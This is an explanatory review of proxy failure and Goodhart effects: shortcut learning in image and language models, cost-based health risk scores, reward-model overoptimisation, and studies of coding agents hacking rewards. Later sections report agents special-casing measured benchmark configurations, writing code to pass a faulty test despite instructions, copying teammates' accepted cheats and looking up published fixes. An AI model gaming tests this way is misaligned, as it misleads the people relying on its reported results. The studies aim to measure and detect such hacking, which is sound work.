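One of the twenty commentaries published with the article challenged its biological examples, including the peacock's tail. John and colleagues treat the peahen as a regulator whose goal is healthy offspring and whose proxy for that goal is a showy tail. In their view, her preference fails if it leads her to males whose tails make them weaker. The commentary denied that this is a failure.

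That view is plausible because, in evolutionary terms, a peahen succeeds by having many descendants, and her sons inherit the tail. If other peahens like such tails, the sons may father enough chicks to make up for shorter lives. On this reading, her proxy has served the goal, and the biologists named the wrong goal. The commentary allowed that proxy failure may occur elsewhere in nature, and suggested warning colours as a better place to look. The same difficulty arises whenever a regulator can't state its own goal. Someone else has to supply one, and whether the proxy has failed depends on which goal they choose.

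The Phillips curve is a harder case for the theory. John and colleagues list the government as the regulator, growth as its goal, and interest and inflation rates as the proxy. They put "gamed" in inverted commas and add that we can also see the agents as responding rationally to incentives. But their first condition requires that agents gain or lose depending on the proxy, and nobody pays Lucas's baker according to the inflation rate. The old relationship breaks because she has learned to expect more inflation. Surrogation also fits poorly if measurement without rewards is enough to cause it, because then the users' understanding changes with no feedback to drive it. Gaming fits well, and so does mimicry where donors do pay for appearances.

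Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) replied in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* that the commentaries had confirmed their main proposition, that the scattered cases reflect one core phenomenon. They welcomed the proposed remedies and suggested a new interdisciplinary field that might be called "proxynomics". The commentaries show that people in very different fields find the description useful. They are weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because a description broad enough to cover both rat farmers and peahens can fit cases that have different causes and need different remedies.

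## Shortcuts learned by machine-learning models

A machine-learning model can come to rely on a surface sign even when nobody is gaming that sign. Training repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average error. Any feature that helps reduce the error gains influence, whether it causes the outcome, results from it or merely happened to accompany it in the training data.

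Suppose a developer wants a program to tell cows from camels, and in all the training photographs the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground give the same answer for every photograph, so they have the same training error. The model will tend to learn whichever rule is easier, and a large patch of green may be easier to detect than the shape of an animal. Taking more photographs in the same places won't help. Testing the model on withheld photographs won't reveal the problem, because the cows in those are on grass too.

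*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. A program that identifies cows by the grassy ground they stand on is using a shortcut, since it would fail on a cow at the beach. The program may look faultless if all the cows in its test photos are on grass.

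### Chest X-rays

An early medical case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

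Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861 on the two hospitals combined, because about nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of those without it came from the NIH.

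Zech and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from both hospitals and tested it on new ones:

| Source of the test X-rays | Score |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did much better on the two hospitals combined than on either alone. Recognising the hospital helps to rank a Mount Sinai X-ray against an NIH one, but not to rank X-rays from the same hospital. The images contained enough information to identify the hospital, since a separate network that the researchers trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. One clue to the hospital was the labels that mark the left or right side of the body.

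To test whether the pneumonia models used such clues, the researchers drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how they divided the cases between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model did better on new X-rays from the training hospitals and worse in Indiana than it had with equal rates.

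This is better evidence than the table, since only the link between hospital and disease had changed. The size of the loss is less certain, because the Indiana X-rays included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Models trained on a single hospital's X-rays did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital.

Those models learned from X-rays labelled with a diagnosis. Many newer systems begin with *unsupervised learning*, in which a model learns from unlabelled data to represent similar images by similar numbers. Other developers build their own programs on that model, so a shortcut it has learned can spread to all of them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts. Researchers call them Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners.

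Researchers combined 2,597 old NIH X-rays with 535 from an online collection to imitate the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of patients were available. They trained a COVID-19 detector on top of PubMedCLIP, an existing model of medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease, was 88.6%. The detector was right about every NIH X-ray, but in the online collection it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. The researchers then traced which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. In their examples of patients with COVID-19, the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays.

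General-purpose image models also learned shortcuts. CLIP recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photograph, and its accuracy at telling types of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture. SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the truck itself, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people. On a balanced set of fish pictures that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. These losses are modest, so the models must also have used features of the trucks and fish themselves.

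Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference more to how the models learned than to the data. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture often reveals the caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to recognise when two crops came from the same picture, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both.

Improving the data can expose a shortcut. In one study, researchers built a simple program that detects faulty products by comparing a photograph of each product with photographs of fault-free ones. It missed 4% of the faults. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removed some meaningless fine detail, the program missed 26%, because it had been relying partly on that detail to detect faults.

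### Sentence structure and exam questions

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Texts on the same subject often share sentence structures as well as content, so a model might guess the subject from the structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this with facts from Wikipedia, grouped by type, such as the country a place is in or the author of a book. They gave every sentence in a group the same sequence of parts of speech, and trained three sizes of the language model OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples.

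They then asked for the same kinds of facts in sentences that followed either the group's own structure or another group's. The table shows how often the largest model gave the expected answer.

| Wording of the test sentence | Group's own structure | Another group's structure |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
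| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

A model that relied on meaning should do about equally well in both columns of the first two rows. It should also stop giving the usual answer when antonyms change the sentence's meaning, but antonyms made almost no difference in the group's own structure. This is like answering "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?" The smaller models showed similar drops.

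In this experiment, sentence structure alone usually didn't produce the expected answer when the words were random, although the best-known example from the work is a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

The researchers created the link between structure and subject themselves, so the experiment shows that models readily learn such a link but not how much ordinary training produces it. They also looked for the link in existing models, counting a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. On one task, judging whether a text was positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 69% with synonyms in familiar templates and 36% with synonyms in the others. But a model that fails on a template for any reason will probably fail on it again with a synonym, so some drop would appear even without a link between structure and subject.

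Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they couldn't confirm what data the model was trained on. They also didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. Six models, including reasoning models, answered both versions.

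The scores of the two reasoning models fell least, from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini. The other four models lost between 26 and 38 percentage points, with the largest drop in Llama 3.3 70B, from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical content is the same in both versions, so a model that reasoned through the case should have kept its score.

But the new version is also harder for someone who reasons. Suppose a student correctly rejects any given wrong option nine times in ten. To choose "None of the other answers", she has to reject all three wrong options, which she will do only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. In the original version, she can doubt all four options and still get the mark by choosing the one that seems most likely. Bedi and colleagues didn't give the questions to doctors, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from this extra difficulty.

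*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tested models on mathematics questions with no correct option, after warning them that this could happen. GPT-5-mini still picked an option about 14% of the time, and the weaker GPT-4.1-nano about 52%. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling the options changed 59.1% of a medical language model's answers. The model chose option A 45.9% of the time, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time. We would expect a model that had memorised the answers to choose the same ones in any order, so memorisation seems unlikely to explain these results.

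In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal (*From Small to Large*, 2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions. The best model scored 94.7% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When the models had to write an answer without seeing the answer options, their average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models built for medicine dropped the most.

Guessing explains little of the 31-point drop. A model that guessed among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer would need to know about 76% of the answers to score 82.3%, so losing the chance to guess would lower its score by only about 6 points. Some of the rest comes from the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it, which affects people too.

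Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested whether models had memorised the questions by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded for about one question in four, but they were just as accurate when answering questions they couldn't reconstruct. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain their high scores, although a model may have seen a question it can't reconstruct. The answer options do seem to explain part of the high scores.

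### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun, and his law also solved problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

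Researchers used Newton's law to simulate ten million sequences of planetary positions in imaginary solar systems. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. In solar systems outside its training data, the model's squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

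As with the gearbox, good predictions don't reveal what is inside. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised an *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a model fills the gaps when it has very little data about a new task. Their simplest case is a counter that moves along a row of five squares:

1. Train a model on long random sequences of the moves "left", "right" and "stay", all starting from the first square.
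2. Label each square 0 or 1 at random.
3. Train the model further on 100 sequences, each with the label of the square where it ends.
4. Ask the model to label other sequences. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square, so a model that keeps track of the square should give them the same label.
5. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. Check how often sequences that end on the same square get the same label, and whether sequences that end on different squares get different ones.

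The probe measures whether the model generalises by square. It doesn't score labels for correctness, because the 100 examples may leave more than one reasonable answer. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, even though its top prediction for the next move had always been legal.

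The state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on simple quantities calculated from the state. Its predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states, and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also tested whether the model could predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After further training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched the model's predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁))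 and didn't depend on distance.

The same search found Newton's law every time when a simple model received the true masses, positions and velocities. That shows the search works, but the simple model's task was easier because it didn't have to infer the masses and velocities from a list of positions.

The planet's mass is particularly hard to infer because a light planet follows almost the same orbit as a heavy one. The force on the planet is proportional to its mass, so the size of the force can't be determined from its positions alone. In the larger test, Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the model two known forces from each solar system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again got a formula that made no physical sense.

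OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did little better, although their training texts certainly included Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave these language models a planet's positions and ten values of the force, described only as "outcomes", and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. This small test shows that these models often failed to recognise where the law applied, but newer models have since replaced them.

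A failed probe shows that a model doesn't extend its knowledge to new tasks in the way a particular theory would. It doesn't show what the model uses instead, and the network may contain relevant knowledge that a little further training doesn't bring out. Results for the board game Othello illustrate both limits. Models trained on game records nearly always chose legal moves but did poorly on the probe. When the researchers trained them to reproduce the board, they often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They seem to have learned as much of the board as they needed to predict a legal move.

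Training on Othello games helped a transformer learn to identify which player had more pieces. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the missing force law to the design of the orbit model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, which was random before training. The codes for neighbouring positions were therefore initially no more alike than those for distant ones, and training only partly restored the spatial map. Without a good map, the model couldn't calculate the distances it needed to work out the force.

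Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. Then they measured how accurately they could read various quantities from the network's internal activity. In the table, 1 means a perfect reading.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
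|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given 100 positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued along it, like Kepler, whereas with two it calculated the force, like Newton. The ellipse gave better long-range predictions because a curve through many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. In this case, training a model to predict as well as possible could lead it away from learning the mechanism.

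As a one-dimensional example, suppose a planet was at 10 and is now at 12. With no force on it, it would next be at 14. If it reaches 13 instead, the shortfall of 1 is proportional to the force. A network that sees only the first two positions has no earlier ones to fit a curve to, so to predict 13 correctly it has to calculate something equivalent to the force.

This doesn't overturn the findings of Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used the same strength for the sun in all their simulations, so the network didn't have to infer masses. Also, reading the force from inside a network shows only that the information is there, not that the network would use it in a new task.

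### How a model learned and what it learned

These experiments show that a model trained on patterns is not always a pattern model, meaning one that contains only patterns. Liu and colleagues trained all their networks to predict positions, but some came to represent the force and others the ellipse.

Researchers examining the inside of neural networks have found both rules of thumb and real algorithms. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had learned clock-style addition, in which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles, a procedure that works for every pair of numbers. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) found a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello games. When they altered that representation, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. This intervention showed that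 the network used the representation to choose its moves.

Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, one of an Othello model and one of arithmetic in language models, that found what the researchers call a "bag of heuristics". In arithmetic, for example, one rule might favour answers between 160 and 169 and another answers that end in 5, which together give 165. Enough such rules can get most ordinary sums right without a general procedure that works for every sum. A large model could easily contain such rules for some tasks and general algorithms for others.

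Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a model is reasoning or relying on a shortcut. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared models with people on 160 problems that involve finding the best explanation. People were right 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, but only 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed. The researchers argue that models which had memorised the problems would have solved nearly all of them, so the models tested were probably reasoning. The result counts against memorisation, but people did slightly worse than chance on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, so the same surface features may have misled both.

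Landgrebe and Smith (2026) take a thoroughly sceptical view in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that high test scores often reflect material from the models' training data. For example, OpenAI stopped reporting results on a well-known set of programming problems in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions. They also point out that low error in training and testing does not guarantee low error once conditions change, and that human life changes constantly.

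In 2026, systems that began as text predictors produced proofs of major open problems in mathematics, in a form that let a computer check every step. Nobody had written these proofs before, so memorisation can't explain them, and such systems can therefore produce original and valid arguments. A model isn't guaranteed to work when conditions change, but it won't necessarily fail, particularly if it has learned a mechanism that still holds.

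These proofs answer only part of the sceptical case. Developers now train such systems on much more than text prediction, including problems with answers that a computer can check. A valid proof also doesn't show whether the system found each step by a general method or by rules of thumb whose mistakes the checker caught. Hospitals, patients and X-ray machines change between training and use, while the rules of logic stay the same. A proof checker rejects any step that only looks right, but no comparable program can check a new patient's diagnosis.

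## Proxy objectives in machine learning

A program that mistakes grass for a cow has learned a bad rule from correct labels. A program can also fail after learning its labels well, if the labels record the wrong quantity. The proxy is then the goal that developers train or instruct the system to achieve, so learning it better doesn't help.

### A label that recorded cost

Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to choose the patients. The software often predicts how much a patient's care will cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such program and found that Black patients were less likely to get a place than White patients who were equally ill. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes this to unequal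 access to care. White patients are more likely to seek treatment, so they have higher costs than equally sick Black patients.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. A check of its accuracy would therefore have found nothing wrong. As an invented example, suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. If the program predicts these costs exactly and the scheme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, a White patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five.

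Suppose a cruder program uses only the number of conditions and predicts $1,800 in costs for each. Its predictions are wrong for everyone, but it admits patients from both groups at five conditions. In this case, the less accurate program serves the health system's goal better.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, and *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports the same figures. They studied a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. An alternative label, the number of active chronic conditions, is closer to need than cost is, but it is still a proxy because it counts only conditions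 that a doctor has diagnosed.

### How a learned reward works

The developers of a language model want it to give good answers, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. They can train a second model to estimate what people prefer:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this for thousands of prompts.
2. They train a *reward model* to give each answer a score, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points 95%.
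3. They optimise the language model against the score. One way is *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Another is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step changes the answers the reward model scores. Suppose the longer answer was better in every comparison people made. The reward model may then keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even at lengths nobody would want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

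### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how much damage such optimisation does, but asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It had 6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

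At first both scores rose. After a while the gold score peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour, using KL divergence, the same quantity that developers use to penalise straying. With d as the square root of that divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
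- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
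| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit of best-of-n selection comes from the first ten answers, and choosing from 60,000 would give a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues settled on their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Bigger reward models withstood more optimisation before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty for straying worked no better than stopping early, but the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. According to the theorems on heavy pressure, if the reward model's only fault were independent, normally distributed error, the gold score would keep rising, as the ability of the employer's top scorer did. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall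 mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, although their experiment didn't separate the causes.

The gold model is also a weak substitute for human judgement in that the experiment treats its choices as the truth, so it can't measure the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that people trained by choosing between its attempts to grasp a ball. It learned only to look as if it was grasping the ball. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a similar pair of reward models and found that enough optimisation could exploit even the larger one, which was supposed to represent the truth.

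Later work asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about any others. The most that optimisation can do is find the best of the answers it knows about. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed

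σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

If p is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, so allowing a divergence above 8.7 doesn't raise the greatest possible gain. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the logarithm to 9.4 and the greatest possible gain by only 4%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gain, so it shows where further optimisation stops being useful but not how much harm it does after that.

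### What counts as reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues identify two difficulties in defining reward hacking. First, the proxy must be a reasonable stand-in for the true reward. Training a system on the opposite of what its developers want would lower the true reward, but nobody would call that reward hacking. Second, the definition needs a threshold, since a mediocre system hasn't necessarily hacked its proxy. Joar Skalse and colleagues had earlier defined an "unhackable" proxy, but only a rescaled copy of the true reward met their definition.

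The solution in *Correlated Proxies* is to compare the system with a *reference policy*, an ordinary way of behaving such as the way people usually drive. The definition has two parts:

- A proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces.
- Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

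In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic on a motorway. The true reward rises as drivers' total travel time falls, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained to raise average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

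This definition captures why the designers trusted the proxy, and it locates the failure in behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never produces. It also leads to a guarantee. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new system's situations and actions differ from the reference policy's. For example, a system that keeps to half of what the reference policy does, in the same proportions, has a χ² of 1, and one that keeps to a tenth has a χ² of 9. If r is 0.9 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation, the first system's true reward must improve by at least 0.63. For the second, the formula gives −0.34, so the true reward may have fallen.

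Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a penalty on χ² and tested it. The table shows the true reward in three simulations; numbers closer to zero are better.

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

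The penalty prevented hacking in all three, but in the pandemic simulation it led to little improvement over the reference policy. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. Someone with only the proxy would have to estimate the right strength.

The threshold also means that a system that slightly improves on a poor reference policy isn't hacking by this definition, even if it ignores most of what people care about. Other researchers therefore use simpler definitions. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts any behaviour that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward as hacking, and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* counts any gain on the proxy without a gain on the real task.

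### Code that was fast only where someone measured it

The choice of definition affects how common reward hacking appears. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked three leading models to speed up programs for graphics chips. In each round, a model proposed a new version, and the search kept it if it ran faster in a set of measured configurations, such as particular data sizes. The instructions required the program to work in other configurations too. After the search, Gallego ran the final version in a configuration that had not been used for scoring.

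In 53 cases the final program was at least 5% faster in the measured configurations, and in 37 of those the improvement carried over to a new configuration. Gallego examined the other 16. Nine programs treated the measured configurations specially. One of these ran 8.14 times as fast as the original in the measured configurations but 0.90 times as fast in the new one. Of the rest, two gave wrong answers in the new configuration and three relied on statistical features of the measured data. The last two were real improvements, but they couldn't show up in the new configuration because it was already running at the hardware's limit.

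The same 53 cases give three different failure rates:

| What counts as a failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No clear gain in the new configuration | 16 | 30% |
| The same, without the two at the hardware limit | 14 | 26% |
| Slower than the original program, or wrong | 12 | 23% |

The last row is closest to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the original program as the reference. Some of those 12 were only a few per cent slower, which could be timing noise.

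The true amount of tailoring was higher than 30%. In four further cases, the task description had accidentally revealed the new configuration, and the models wrote programs with special code for it, which passed the test. When Gallego repeated the searches without revealing the configuration, the special code disappeared.

Nobody had asked the models to game the measurements. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it was specialising for "the benchmark case". On another, it never mentioned the new configuration in its reasoning over ten rounds, yet its final program was twice as fast as the original in the measured configurations and about three times slower in the new one. Selecting programs for measured speed can produce this failure whether or not the model has planned it.

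*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of attempts and reports higher rates of reward hacking. On one set of graphics-chip tasks, 73.8% of optimisations improved the proxy without improving the real task, and on a set of algorithm problems 46.8% did. The rate rose from 26.4% at 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% at 100 steps. These tasks, models and definitions differ from Gallego's. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates because "reward hacking" covers several distinct mechanisms.

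*Beneath the Diff* (2026) studied agents that improve machine-learning code and found that their gains failed to carry over from a proxy test to a second test because the agents adapted to the proxy, not because the tests measured different skills. It used a score on which 1 means that a gain carries over in full. Improvements already known to be good scored 0.93 on average, and changes designed to help only the proxy scored 0.11. A search that didn't adapt to its earlier results scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the same pairs of tests on which the adaptive agents scored low, which shows that the tests were similar enough for gains to carry over.

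In one run described in *The Little Scientist* (2026), a genomics model's score on the full benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as an agent kept improving a proxy that was easier to compute. This kind of failure doesn't require the agent to adapt. When the researchers collected single attempts and ranked them by the proxy, the attempt with the highest proxy score also did badly on the full benchmark.

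Better tests remove much of the problem. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests and a fairer speed baseline, and an audit of the 453 programs that still looked faster confirmed only six hacks. The auditors were language models, so they may have missed some. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent's solutions each contained between 19 and 41 memorised answers. After the researchers redesigned the test, partly by withholding some of the data, the agent's solutions contained none. The agent still tuned its work to the visible score, but this did no harm. The redesign changed four things at once, so the study can't show which mattered.

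Whether a behavior counts as reward hacking can depend on what the test is for. Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the published fix in 63% of its successes on a test built from real software bugs. A programmer who did this at work would be saving time, but it counts as reward hacking here because the test was supposed to measure whether the model could work out the fix itself.

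### Cheating that spreads between agents

In Gallego's experiment, a model could have been careless about configurations it never got feedback on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents explicitly told not to cheat. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the rule by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

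Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that the gap came from one sentence, which promised teams that any code passing the tests they could see would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

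When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of 172 agents who saw the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one comparison, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

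Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

There are at least two possible reasons why agents copy cheats, and both may apply. An accepted cheat may look like permission, which would explain the effect of the labels. Any cheat also shows a method that works on a test no honest program can pass, which would explain why agents copy even cheats marked as rejected.

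The results don't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Every problem had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The figures therefore measure how cheating spreads under these conditions, not how often working teams of agents cheat.

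### Sorting and detecting the cases

In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, in which another party actively exploits the proxy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) classifies some recent agent behaviour as adversarial. It proposes a mapping between the law's four variants and the categories of exploit in Terminal-Wrench, a collection of sessions in which agents carried out tasks on a computer. Under this mapping, programs that pass a check but contain almost nothing the user asked for are extremal, solutions that meet the wording of a request but defeat its purpose are causal, and cases in which the agent takes the expected answer from the checking program are adversarial.

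Sorting them is useful because each variant calls for a different remedy. But Belenky and colleagues haven't yet labelled the individual sessions, and some assignments are debatable. For example, a nearly empty program that passes a check could also count as adversarial if the agent wrote it to deceive the checker. The agents had been told to look for exploits, so the collection can't show how often each variant occurs unprompted.

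Their small detector caught 83% of the hacks, with false alarms on 5% of honest sessions. It relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and a version trained only on the agents' actions and the computer's output caught 23%. Language models that read a whole session can also detect hacks well. *EvilGenie* (2025), which observed explicit reward hacking by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, found that such a judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added little.

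### Checking the judge

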